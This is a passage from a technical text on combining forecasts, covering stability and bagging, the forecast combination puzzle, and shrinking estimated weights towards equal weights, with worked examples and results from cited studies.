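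Jensen's inequality does not guarantee such results, because sMAPE is not convex. The ranking is also indirect evidence, since it compares entries with one another rather than each combination with its own members. Skilled entrants may have been more likely to combine forecasts.

Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) give a more direct comparison in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*. They trained the same 11 models on 50 datasets, with about 90,000 series in total, and tested 33 ways of combining the models' forecasts. They held back the last stretch of every series for testing and used five earlier stretches to choose models and fit weights. The table gives errors relative to the median of the models' forecasts, so each column has its own baseline.

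| Method | Point forecasts | Probability forecasts | Probability forecasts, five best models removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the models | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One model, chosen on validation data | 1.026 | 1.001 | 1.058 |
| Convex weights, built by adding one model at a time | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| Several combinations, combined again | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

A selected model is harder to beat than the average member. For probability forecasts, the median and the selected model had almost the same error, but the selected model had the better average rank over the 50 datasets. Combining the models with fitted convex weights gave an error about 5 per cent lower than either.

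When Bosch and colleagues removed the five strongest models, selection fell 6 per cent behind the median, which they attribute to the loss of Chronos, the strongest single model. The ambiguity decomposition suggests the same pattern, since a simple average is most likely to do worse than the best model when that model is far better than the rest. Their figures come from a single random seed. They also chose the representative of each method type by its rank on the test data, which slightly favours types with several variants over selection, which had only one.

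Combining can also help when all the members are strong. *TimeCopilot* (2025) combined three leading pretrained forecasting models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 24 datasets and more than 144,000 series, and the combination ranked first among the entries that others could reproduce.

Simple averages can be less accurate than a selected model, as they were on all five datasets in the experiment by Hasson and colleagues. This is consistent with Jensen's inequality because the selected model can be much better than the average member.

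## How averaging stabilises estimates from small samples

A forecasting procedure is unstable if a small change in the data can cause a large change in the forecast. Selecting a single model is often unstable when the sample is small, because one or two observations can determine which of two similar models has the lower error.

Suppose models A and B have total squared errors of 432 and 450, so A is selected. The next day, A forecasts 8, B forecasts 14, and the outcome is 14. A's total rises to 468 and B's stays at 450, so B is selected instead. If the models forecast 8 and 14 again the day after, that one observation has moved the selected forecast by 6, from 8 to 14.

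A forecaster could instead weight each model in inverse proportion to its total squared error. The small change in the evidence about the two models then lowers the weight on A from 0.51 to 0.49 and moves the combined forecast by only 0.12, from 10.94 to 11.06.

Other ways of choosing weights can be much less stable. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, warn of "bouncing betas", which are least-squares weights that shift a lot after minor changes in the sample because the forecasts are highly correlated. Suppose a forecaster uses 50 days of data to fit least-squares weights that sum to one for two forecasts, and the combination fitted to the first 49 days misses the last day's outcome by 1. If the two forecasts always differed by 1, including the last day moves each weight by 0.02. If they always differed by 0.1, it moves each weight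 by 0.2. The larger shift does little harm while the forecasts stay close, but if they later differ by 6, it changes the combined forecast by 1.2. Convex weights limit the damage because they keep the combined forecast within the range of the candidates.

### Unstable selection and bagging

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, asked how much accuracy a statistician loses by not knowing which model in a sequence predicts best. He compared subset selection, which keeps some variables in a regression and drops the rest, with ridge regression, which keeps them all but shrinks their coefficients. Changing a single observation can change which variables subset selection keeps, but it moves ridge coefficients only slightly.

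In one simulation, Breiman generated samples of 60 observations with 30 variables and used cross-validation to choose how many variables to keep or how far to shrink. He also stabilised subset selection by rerunning it on many altered copies of the data and averaging the predictions. The table gives each procedure's average excess risk per observation over the crystal-ball choice, with a noise variance of 1.

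| Procedure | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Subset selection | 0.175 |
| Averaged over samples that each omit ten observations | 0.118 |
| Averaged over samples with noise added to the outcomes | 0.082 |
| Nonnegative garrote | 0.072 |
| Ridge regression | 0.060 |

The nonnegative garrote (Breiman, 1995, *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*) shrinks some coefficients, sets others to zero, and has intermediate stability. At best, averaging roughly halved the loss from unstable selection, but methods that were stable to begin with lost less.

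Bagging, which averages models fitted to bootstrap samples, applies the same idea to any fitting method. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) started from an ideal case in which the forecaster has many independent samples and averages the models fitted to them. This average has a lower expected squared error than a single fitted model, and the difference equals the variance of the single model's prediction across samples. In practice, forecasters have only one sample and use bootstrap samples instead, which reduces accuracy somewhat. The reduction in variance usually outweighs this loss when the fitting method is unstable, but a stable method has little variance to remove, so bagging can make its predictions slightly worse.

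In Breiman's experiments, bagging reduced the squared error of regression trees by 21 to 46 per cent on five datasets. He also bagged subset selection on samples of 60 observations. Bagging helped substantially when 15 or 27 of the 30 variables mattered, but when only three did, selection was already nearly optimal and the best bagged predictor was no better than the best subset.

### From stability to the generalisation gap

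Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned this idea into a bound. Let $\hat f_S$ be the predictor that a procedure returns from the sample $S$, and $\hat f_{S\setminus i}$ the one it returns without observation $i$. The procedure has uniform stability $\beta$ if, for every sample, every $i$ and every possible observation $z=(x,y)$,

$$\big|\ell(\hat f_S,z)-\ell(\hat f_{S\setminus i},z)\big|\le\beta ,$$

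where $\ell(f,z)$ is short for $\ell(f(x),y)$.

To bound the average gap, assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that their order does not affect the procedure. Draw a new observation $z'$, and let $S^i$ be the sample with $z_i$ replaced by $z'$. The average risk is $\mathbb E\,\ell(\hat f_S,z')$. The average training error is $\mathbb E\,\ell(\hat f_S,z_i)$, because every observation in the sample has the same role. Exchanging the names of $z_i$ and $z'$ turns this into $\mathbb E\,\ell(\hat f_{S^i},z')$, so

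$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat f_S)-\hat R(\hat f_S)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\ell(\hat f_S,z')-\ell(\hat f_{S^i},z')\big]\le2\beta .$$

The average gap is exactly the amount by which a procedure predicts an observation better, on average, when it has trained on that observation. The inequality holds because removing $z_i$ from $S$ and adding $z'$ gives $S^i$, and each step changes the loss by at most $\beta$.

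In the earlier bread shop example, one model always forecasts 10 loaves and the other always forecasts 14. Suppose daily sales are now equally likely to be either number, and the shop has 100 days of data. Fitted convex weights forecast the average of past sales, so removing one day changes the forecast by at most 0.04 loaves and the squared loss by at most 0.32. If the shop instead selects a single model and the two are nearly tied, removing one day can reverse the selection and change the squared loss by 16.

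| | Select a model | Fit convex weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability β | 16 | 0.32 |
| Stability bound on the average gap | 32 | 0.64 |
| Rademacher bound on the average gap | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Average gap | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The Rademacher bound, obtained by contraction, is the same for selecting one model as for fitting weights, because it covers every predictor the forecaster might have returned and the convex hull adds no complexity. The stability bound depends on the procedure used, so it can show that fitting weights overfits less in this example. For selection, however, the stability bound is useless because it is no smaller than 16, and no loss in this example exceeds that. It is this large because it is based on the worst sample, in which the models are almost tied, however rarely such a sample occurs.

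Stability can also bound the generalisation gap where complexity cannot. Bousquet and Elisseeff cite nearest-neighbour classification, which predicts from the most similar past cases. Its class of possible classifiers has infinite VC dimension, but removing one observation seldom changes its prediction.

Their bound for a single sample is weaker. If losses lie between 0 and $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

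$$R(\hat f_S)\le\hat R(\hat f_S)+2\beta+(4n\beta+c)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

At 95 per cent confidence, this bound allows a gap of about 18 for the fitted weights after 100 days, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. After 10,000 days it allows about 1.8. For a short record, stability is therefore more useful for explaining the average gap than for certifying a particular forecast.

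### Fixed weights and learned weights

Suppose the forecaster refits the candidate models as well as the weights when an observation is removed. Write $f_j'$ and $w_j'$ for the new forecasts and weights. The combined forecast changes by

$$\sum_jw_jf_j-\sum_jw_j'f_j'=\sum_jw_j\,(f_j-f_j')+\sum_j(w_j-w_j')\,f_j' .$$

With fixed weights the second sum is zero. The first has absolute value at most $\sum_jw_j|f_j-f_j'|$, so the combination moves no further than the weighted average of its members' movements. If removing an observation moves one forecast by 0.1 and another by 0.5, their equally weighted average moves by 0.3 if they move in the same direction and by 0.2 if they move in opposite directions. Both are more than 0.1, so a combination can be less stable than its most stable member.

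Learned weights add the second sum. For convex weights, its size is at most half the total change in the weights, multiplied by the range of the refitted forecasts. In the opening example, the bound is $0.02\times6=0.12$. Selection is the extreme case because switching models moves a full unit of weight, so the forecast can jump across the whole range.

Bousquet and Elisseeff argue that a procedure must depart significantly from minimising training error to be stable by their definition. The fitted weights in the bread shop are an exception. The two forecasts differ by 4 loaves every day, so each day is equally informative about the weights. If two forecasts differed on only one day, that day alone would determine the weights.

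One remedy is to penalise weights for moving away from their starting values. Bousquet and Elisseeff analyse weights that minimise the weighted average of the models' training errors plus $\lambda$ times the relative entropy, which measures how far the weights have moved. The loss is that of a forecaster who picks a model at random, using the weights as probabilities. If losses are at most $c$, then $\beta\le c^2/(\lambda n)$.

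With 100 days of data, losses of up to 16 and two models with equal starting weights, $\lambda=32$ gives $\beta\le0.08$. But if the models' training errors are 7.2 and 8.8, their weights are 0.51 and 0.49, so the data have almost no influence on the weights. With $\lambda=1$, the weights are 0.83 and 0.17, but the bound on $\beta$ rises to 2.56.

### A guarantee for bagging any method

Earlier results on bagging mostly showed that it preserves or improves the stability of a method that is already stable. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to procedures that use random numbers, and its guarantee for bagging depends on the stability of the method being bagged. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) removed that condition.

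They call a procedure $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if, for every dataset and every new input, at most a share $\delta$ of the observations would each move the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ if removed. Suppose predictions lie between 0 and 1, each model uses a random share $p$ of the $n$ observations, drawn without replacement, and the forecaster averages over all possible draws. Bagging is then $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable whenever

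$$\delta\varepsilon^2\ge\frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

With 100 observations and samples that each contain half the data, at most 10 per cent of the observations can each move the prediction by more than 0.16. With 1,000 observations, that threshold falls to 0.05. The theorem makes no assumption about the fitting method or the source of the data.

Removing observation $i$ leaves the average prediction over the samples that do not contain it. An observation therefore has a large influence only if predictions from samples with it differ greatly from those without it. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4 across samples. The variance due to individual observations cannot add up to more than this, so only a few observations can have a large influence.

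The guarantee leaves out several things that a forecaster may need:

- One observation can still move the prediction by as much as $p$. This happens with a method that memorises its training data and predicts 1 for inputs it has seen and 0 for all others.
- For the same reason, the theorem does not bound the gap between risk and training error. Soloff and colleagues recommend the leave-one-out error, which tests each observation on a model fitted without it.
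- Averaging over all possible samples is impractical. In the example with 100 observations, about 290 random samples are enough to guarantee twice the stated values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.
- If predictions have no fixed limits, the guarantee is relative to how much they vary between samples, so it may allow large movements.

Training each model on a smaller sample makes bagging more stable but may make each model worse. Using a tenth of the data lowers the figure from 0.16 to 0.05 but leaves each model only ten observations. A follow-up result in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) covers the removal of several observations at once.

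In simulations, Soloff and colleagues found that logistic regression with 200 inputs was highly unstable when fitted to 500 observations, while the bagged version met the guarantee. With 1,000 observations, logistic regression was already stable, and bagging made little difference to its stability.

### Averaging as shrinkage

Stability alone does not prove that a combination forecasts better. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, prove this for nested regressions. They choose non-negative weights that minimise training error plus penalties for complexity, and compare the result with the single regression that a criterion such as AIC or BIC would select. (Both criteria add a penalty for each parameter to the training error.)

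The combination has strictly lower risk than the selected regression if each regression, including the smallest, adds at least three parameters and the forecaster sets the penalties suitably. This holds for every regression function, noise level and sample size, so it is a stronger kind of result than the aggregation rates, which compare worst cases and ignore constants. The proof requires fixed inputs, normal noise of known variance, and a sequence of regressions chosen without using the outcomes.

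The improvement comes from shrinkage, or pulling estimates towards zero. Selection keeps all or none of what a larger regression adds to a smaller one, while the combination keeps only part of it. Suppose the noise variance is 1, a regression adds six parameters to the previous one, and the earlier regressions improved the fit by more per parameter. The table shows the share of the regression's addition that each method keeps, for one choice of penalties.

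| Fall in the sum of squared errors | Selection by AIC | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.90 |

The estimates from both methods jump when the fall passes 12, but the combination's estimate jumps only half as far. The combination also shrinks an addition less when the evidence for that addition is stronger. Chen and colleagues show that the combination equals the average of the regressions that selection would pick if the penalty per parameter were drawn at random from a particular distribution. In the third row, that random penalty is low enough to keep the addition 70 per cent of the time.

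James and Stein found a similar effect when estimating three or more means at once from normal data. Shrinking the estimates by a suitable data-dependent amount lowers their total expected squared error, whatever the true means are. Their rule would keep 0.80 of the addition in the third row. With only one or two means, such shrinkage is not certain to help. Chen and colleagues similarly require three added parameters, although they do not know whether this condition is necessary.

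The fitted weights always sum to less than one, and Chen and colleagues found that forcing them to sum to one can make the forecasts worse. The theory of convex weights still covers this result, because a forecaster can make the combination convex by adding a model that always predicts zero and giving it the remaining weight. The selection method in the theorem may also choose this zero model.

The guaranteed improvement shrinks as the sample grows or the signal becomes stronger relative to the noise. In simulations with 1,000 observations and 50 nested regressions, the combination beat even the oracle's single regression when the signal was weak, but the methods performed about equally well when it was strong.

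### When a stable forecast is wrong

A stable forecast responds little to chance variation in the sample, but it may be stable only because it does not respond to real changes either. For example, a model that forecasts that a shop will sell 12 loaves every day, whatever the data, is perfectly stable, but it is useless if the shop starts selling 30.

In Breiman's simulations, ridge regression lost little from imperfect tuning, but even its best version was less accurate than the best versions of the other methods unless there were many small coefficients, because it could not fit a mixture of large and small ones. Subset selection often had a good model available but failed to choose it. Averaging mainly helps with this failure to choose the right model.

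The stability argument is also weak when one model is clearly better, because removing an observation then rarely changes which model is chosen. The table gives average risks for the shop, where one model always forecasts 10 and the other always forecasts 14.

| Probability of selling 14 | Days of data | Select a model | Fit convex weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 | 7.85 | 4.75 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 7.45 | 4.00 |
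| 0.95 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

In the third row, selection does better because five days are nearly always enough to identify the better model but too few to estimate the weights well. In the last row, the estimated weights do slightly better because the best combination is slightly more accurate than the better model and 100 days are enough to come close to it. With ample data, selection therefore reliably finds the best model, but it is preferable to weighting only if no combination is more accurate than that model.

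A forecaster can check whether averaging is likely to help by removing observations one at a time and repeating the selection. If the same model wins every time by a wide margin, averaging has little instability to remove, and a single model is easier to explain and maintain. If the winner keeps changing and the candidates' forecasts differ, the selected model's forecast depends partly on chance.

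## Why equal weights often beat estimated weights

Equal weights do not depend on the data, so they do not vary from sample to sample. They also ignore any evidence about which models are accurate and which make the same mistakes. Weights estimated from this evidence often forecast no better in practice, although the extra information should help.

### The weights that minimise the error variance

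Suppose two unbiased forecasts, A and B, have errors with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$. With a weight of $w$ on A and $1-w$ on B, the combined error has variance

$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_A^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_B^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that Bates and Granger derived in 1969,

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_B^2-\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{D},\qquad D=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B .$$

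Here $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Completing the square gives $V(w)=V(w^*)+D\,(w-w^*)^2$, so the loss from a wrong weight grows with the square of its distance from $w^*$.

For more candidates, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of their errors. At the best weights, every candidate's error has the same covariance with the combined error. Otherwise the forecaster could lower the variance by moving weight from a candidate with a higher covariance to one with a lower covariance. These covariances are the entries of $\Sigma w$, so $\Sigma w$ must be a multiple of $\mathbf 1$, the vector of ones. Making the weights sum to one gives

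$$w^*=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},\qquad V(w^*)=\frac{1}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

Equal weights are therefore optimal exactly when every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum. This holds if all forecasts have the same error variance and every pair has the same error correlation, but it can also hold when one forecast is more accurate than the others. Suppose three forecasts have error variances of 1, 1.2 and 1.2. The errors of the most accurate forecast have a covariance of 0.5 with those of each of the other two, whose errors have a covariance of 0.3 with each other. Every row then sums to 2, and the most accurate forecast gets no extra weight because its errors covary more with those of the other forecasts.

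### When the best weights are negative

The formula does not keep the weights between 0 and 1. If A's errors have a standard deviation of 1, B's have 2, and the correlation is 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 on A and −0.33 on B, which give a combined variance of 0.8. The best convex combination is A alone, with a variance of 1, and equal weights give a variance of 2.05.

B's weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds $\sigma_A/\sigma_B$, which is 0.5 here. B's error then tends to be in the same direction as A's but larger, so the difference between the forecasts indicates whether A is too high or too low. If A forecasts 102 and B forecasts 105, the best combination is 101.

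*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) shows that when two forecasts, A and B, are highly correlated and about equally accurate, the best weights are very sensitive to small differences in accuracy. At a correlation of 0.95, the best weight on A is 0.98 if the standard deviation of B's errors is 5 per cent higher than that of A's, and 0 if it is 5 per cent lower. With 30 observations, the estimated ratio of the standard deviations has a standard error of about 6 per cent, so chance can easily move the estimated weight that far.

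Requiring non-negative weights has the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariance matrix, a result that Radchenko and colleagues take from work by Jagannathan and Ma on investment portfolios. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the covariance is 1.6 and B's variance is 4. The convex solution puts all the weight on A. The unconstrained formula would give the same answer if the covariance were 1.0 and B's variance were 2.8:

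$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1.6\\1.6&4\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1.0\\1.0&2.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Imposing the constraint thus amounts to assuming that part of the estimated covariance is sampling error. This corrects some of the error if the estimate is too high, but raises the variance from 0.8 to 1 if the true covariance is 1.6.

Radchenko and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary lower limit for the weights. They let each weight fall to a negative threshold, which they choose by testing forecasts on held-back data. Compared with equal weights, this could lower the error on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters by more than 10 per cent for inflation and more than 20 per cent for unemployment. Convex weights may therefore be too restrictive when the candidates share a bias or overlap heavily.

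### The puzzle and the cost of estimation

In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson combined forecasts of output growth in seven countries and found that the simple average was among the most accurate methods. They coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones. In 2015 Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers and concluded that complexity usually made forecasts less accurate. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that forecasters still had little guidance on how to solve the puzzle.

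The best-known explanation is error in estimating the weights. Smith and Wallis (2009) supported it in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. They also judged the simple average's advantage in that study too small to matter in practice.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory. The usual derivation of optimal weights treats them as fixed numbers, but an estimated weight $\hat w$ varies from sample to sample. If $\hat w$ and the two forecasts are jointly normal, and the outcome is a fixed number, the combined forecast has

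$$\text{bias}=\operatorname{Cov}(\hat w,f_A-f_B),$$

$$\text{variance}=V(\mathbb E\hat w)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat w)\,D+\operatorname{Cov}(\hat w,f_A-f_B)^2 .$$

With fixed weights, the bias would be zero and the variance would be only $V(w)$. If normality does not hold, further terms can change which average weight is best.

If the forecaster estimates the weight on separate data, the covariance is zero. If the estimate is also right on average, the combined forecast has a variance of $V(w^*)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat w)D$, compared with $V(w^*)+(w^*-\tfrac12)^2D$ for equal weights. So equal weights forecast better whenever the standard error of the estimated weight is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half. For example, if the best weight is 0.6 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.2, equal weights forecast better because 0.2 is larger than the distance of 0.1.

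Claeskens and colleagues tested this on simulated series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast used the latest observation and the other used the one before it. Both forecasts used the true parameters, so only the weights had to be estimated, using 30 observations. The table gives the variance of the combined forecast's error for three of their settings, and the lowest variance possible with known weights.

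| Error variances of the two forecasts | Best known weights | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring covariance | Estimated, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 and 1.19 | 1.032 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 1.10 and 1.27 | 1.094 | 1.125 | 1.120 | 1.137 |
| 2.78 and 1.69 | 1.614 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |

When the forecasts are equally accurate, the full formula can only raise the variance, and does so by about 3.5 per cent. In the last row, the forecasts differ so much in accuracy that both kinds of estimated weights comfortably beat equal weights.

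The fourth column ignores the covariances and uses weights inversely proportional to each forecast's error variance, a recommendation that Smith and Wallis also support. These weights are always convex. In all three rows they perform better than both of the other practical methods or close to the better one, because variances alone are much easier to estimate.

Besides estimation error, equal weights may do better because the best weights drift over time. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) attributes the puzzle to weak statistical tests and the common practice of fitting the models and the weights in separate steps.

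### How much there is to gain

Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, asked how large that gain could be. They split each forecast error into two parts. One is the unforecastable part of the outcome, which has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and affects every forecaster equally. The other is the forecaster's own noise, with covariance matrix $\Omega$ across forecasters. With $n$ observations and $M$ forecasts, the expected advantage of estimated weights over equal weights is

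$$\left(\frac{\mathbf 1'\Omega\mathbf 1}{M^2}-\frac1{\mathbf 1'\Omega^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)-\left(\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\frac1{\mathbf 1'\Omega^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)\frac{M-1}{n}.$$

The first bracket is the gain from knowing the best weights. The rest is the error added by estimating them, which is a share $(M-1)/n$ of the lowest achievable error variance and agrees with the $M/n$ rate for learning weights. Estimating the weights improves accuracy only if the gain is a larger share of that variance.

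The correlation between forecasts has no separate effect on this added loss. With two forecasts, the variance of the estimated weight is about $(\sigma_\varepsilon^2+v)/(nD)$, where $v$ is the noise variance at the best weights. An error in the weight adds $D$ times the square of that error to the expected loss, so $D$ cancels.

Suppose two forecasters have uncorrelated noise with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a noise variance of 0.6, while equal weights give 0.625. If the unforecastable variance is 1, estimating the weights from $n$ observations adds an expected $1.6/n$ to the error variance. This is less than the 0.025 difference only when $n$ is more than 64, so estimated weights need over 16 years of quarterly data to be more accurate on average. Even with unlimited data, they would reduce the total error variance only from 1.625 to 1.600.

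Estimated weights need a longer record to beat equal weights when the outcome is harder to predict. If the unforecastable variance is 4 instead of 1, the break-even point rises from 64 to 184 observations. The unforecastable part of the outcome adds noise to the past errors from which the forecaster estimates the weights, and better weights cannot reduce that part.

Elliott and Liao then looked at forecasts of US output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968. They took every group of three forecasters who had all answered in more than 40 of the same quarters, 6,648 groups in total. Out of sample, equal weights did better than estimated weights in about half of the groups, so neither method clearly won. The groups share many forecasters and quarters, so they are far from 6,648 independent tests.

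The forecasters had similar accuracy, and every pair had positively correlated noise. Elliott and Liao therefore simulated forecasts with equal variances and random non-negative correlations. The table shows some of their results for five forecasts and 100 observations, with the noise variance and the unforecastable variance both set to 1. "Best subset" means averaging the group of forecasts that had the lowest past error.

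| Simulated forecasts | Best known weights | Estimated weights | Equal weights | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random correlations, best weights non-negative | 1.463 | 1.525 | 1.487 | 1.513 |
| Random correlations, best weights may be negative | 1.404 | 1.463 | 1.532 | 1.519 |
| Best weights average two forecasts and drop three | 1.500 | 1.563 | 1.655 | 1.522 |

In the first row, equal weights are so close to the best weights that estimating weights cannot improve accuracy. Estimated weights are more accurate in the second row, where the best combination may lie outside the convex hull. The last row shows the worst case for equal weights, according to a theorem that assumes equal variances, non-negative correlations and non-negative best weights. In that case, some forecasts have uncorrelated noise and the rest are nearly copies of one another. The best weights average the uncorrelated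 forecasts and ignore the near-copies. A forecaster in that position should discard the near-copies and average the other forecasts, which is simpler than estimating five weights.

The estimated weights in these simulations only had to sum to one, so they could be negative. The results therefore provide little evidence about fitted convex weights, which are more stable because they cannot be negative. In the experiments by Bosch and colleagues, fitted convex weights beat a simple benchmark, the median forecast. The puzzle is a weaker argument against convex weights than against the full optimal formula.

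### Matching the best forecaster or beating it

Whether equal weights do well also depends on how much a combination can improve on the best candidate. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes combining for adaptation from combining for improvement. The aim in adaptation is to match the best candidate without knowing which one it is, when that candidate is already about as good as any combination. Combining is for improvement when a combination can clearly beat every candidate.

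They illustrate each with a simple simulation. For adaptation, the outcome depends on one variable plus noise. One forecast uses that variable, and the other is the historical average. For improvement, the outcome depends on two independent variables, and each forecast uses only one of them. If every variable and the noise have variance 1, and the models are fitted perfectly, the error variances are as follows:

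| Aim | Better single forecast | Equal weights | Best weights of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Improvement | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Equal weights are 25 per cent worse than the better forecast in the adaptation example and 25 per cent better in the improvement example. The best weights in the last row are 1 and 1, because these forecasts should be added, as in the easy simulations by Zou and colleagues. If the weights must sum to one, equal weights are the best choice in that row.

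Qian and colleagues compared equal weights with a regression of the outcome on the forecasts and with AFTER, which shifts weight towards candidates with smaller past errors and is designed to match the best one. They fitted the two models on the first 60 of the 100 observations in each simulated series. In the adaptation case, AFTER did about as well as equal weights or better, while regression did worse than equal weights when the signal was weak. In the improvement case, equal weights beat AFTER, and regression beat equal weights only when the signal was strong. A study that tests a single sophisticated method can therefore produce the puzzle by using one that doesn't suit the problem.

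Their solution is to treat the simple average as another candidate. The forecaster makes three combined forecasts, using equal weights, AFTER and regression, and then applies AFTER to the results. Under their conditions, the final forecast is nearly as accurate as the best of the three or the best original forecast, with an added error of at most order $\log M/n$. In the simulations, it stayed close to regression when the signal was strong and to equal weights when it was weak.

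Qian and colleagues also doubt that the simple average is robust. If two forecasts have independent errors with variance 1, the error of their average has a variance of 0.5. Including an exact copy of one forecast adds no information, but it raises that forecast's total weight to two thirds and the variance to 0.56. In their simulations, adding a useless or redundant forecast hurt the simple average and left AFTER almost unchanged.

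Equal weights may look good in published studies because researchers have already removed the bad candidate models. In another simulation, Qian and colleagues ranked 20 regressions and combined only the best. The error of AFTER was 5.5 per cent lower than that of equal weights when they kept the top 80 per cent, but the difference was 0.2 per cent when they kept the top 10 per cent (two models). They add that researchers tend not to emphasise cases in which the simple average fails.

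### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A forecaster can also go part of the way from the estimated weights to equal weights:

$$w_j=\frac{\lambda}{M}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat w_j ,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

For two forecasts, let $d$ be the distance between the best weight and one half, and let $s$ be the standard error of an unbiased estimate of the best weight from separate data. If we move the estimate a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards one half, the expected squared error in the weight is $\lambda^2d^2+(1-\lambda)^2s^2$, which is lowest at $\lambda=s^2/(s^2+d^2)$. The optimal shrinkage is therefore greater when the estimate is noisier or the best weight is closer to one half.

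In the earlier example with 64 observations, $d$ and $s$ are both 0.1, so the best $\lambda$ is one half. Equal and estimated weights each have an expected error variance of 1.625. The compromise has 1.6125, which is less than 1 per cent lower. The forecaster also has to estimate $\lambda$, because $d$ depends on the unknown best weight.

The idea goes back to a 1990 article by Diebold and Pauly, and several papers from 2026 develop it. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate the weights on one period, choose $\lambda$ on a later one, and apply this method to 13 forecasts of the return on US shares over Treasury bills. At a horizon of one month, the chosen $\lambda$ was usually close to 1, and the shrunken weights beat the historical average return even when equal weights and estimated weights both failed to. At 12 and 24 months, a version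 of the estimated weights did better. The gains were smaller with data extended to the end of 2024.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, start from the simple average $\bar f$ and add only the individual deviations that help:

$$f_c=\bar f+\sum_j\beta_j\,(f_j-\bar f).$$

If every $\beta_j$ is zero, the forecast is the simple average. The deviations add up to zero, so the implied weights sum to one, though some may be negative. Lee and Lee combined 119 forecasts for each of five monthly US series, estimated the coefficients on 480 months, and tested the combined forecasts on 120 months. The table compares ordinary regression with boosting, which adds deviations in very small steps. Figures below 1 mean the squared error is lower than that of the simple average.

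| Series | Regression, one month ahead | Boosting, one month ahead | Boosting, three months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 1.63 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Consumer prices (CPI) | 2.06 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Consumption prices (PCE) | 1.52 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Industrial production | 1.54 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Regression's failure is expected with 119 forecasts, because $(M-1)/n$ is already 25 per cent. Boosting reduced the error by about 12 per cent or more for three series at one month, but most of that gain disappeared at three months. Lee and Lee tried four methods of estimating the coefficients, and the most accurate method differed between series, so a forecaster who had to choose one in advance would probably gain less than the best figures suggest.

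A forecaster can also shrink towards weights other than equal ones. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, choose convex weights that stay near a set of prior weights, usually based on past accuracy, while giving less weight to forecasts far from the current consensus. The method beat leading alternatives on Walmart sales and on the Survey of Professional Forecasters. It does not require the forecasters to have a common track record, which helps when people join and leave a survey. However, it may give too little weight to a forecaster who disagrees with the rest because they know something the others do not. The theory also does not establish an advantage over equal weights. It shows only that the error falls at the same rate as with equal weights when the number of forecasters grows.

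### Weights learned on simulated series

If the main obstacle is a shortage of data, a forecaster could learn how to combine models from simulated series, which are unlimited. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) did this in *The Simulacrum* for two standard families of forecasting model, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. They simulated a series from each family using the same random shocks and mixed the two with a random convex weight. A neural network trained on many such mixtures learned to forecast them directly, without fitting either model or estimating weights in a separate step.

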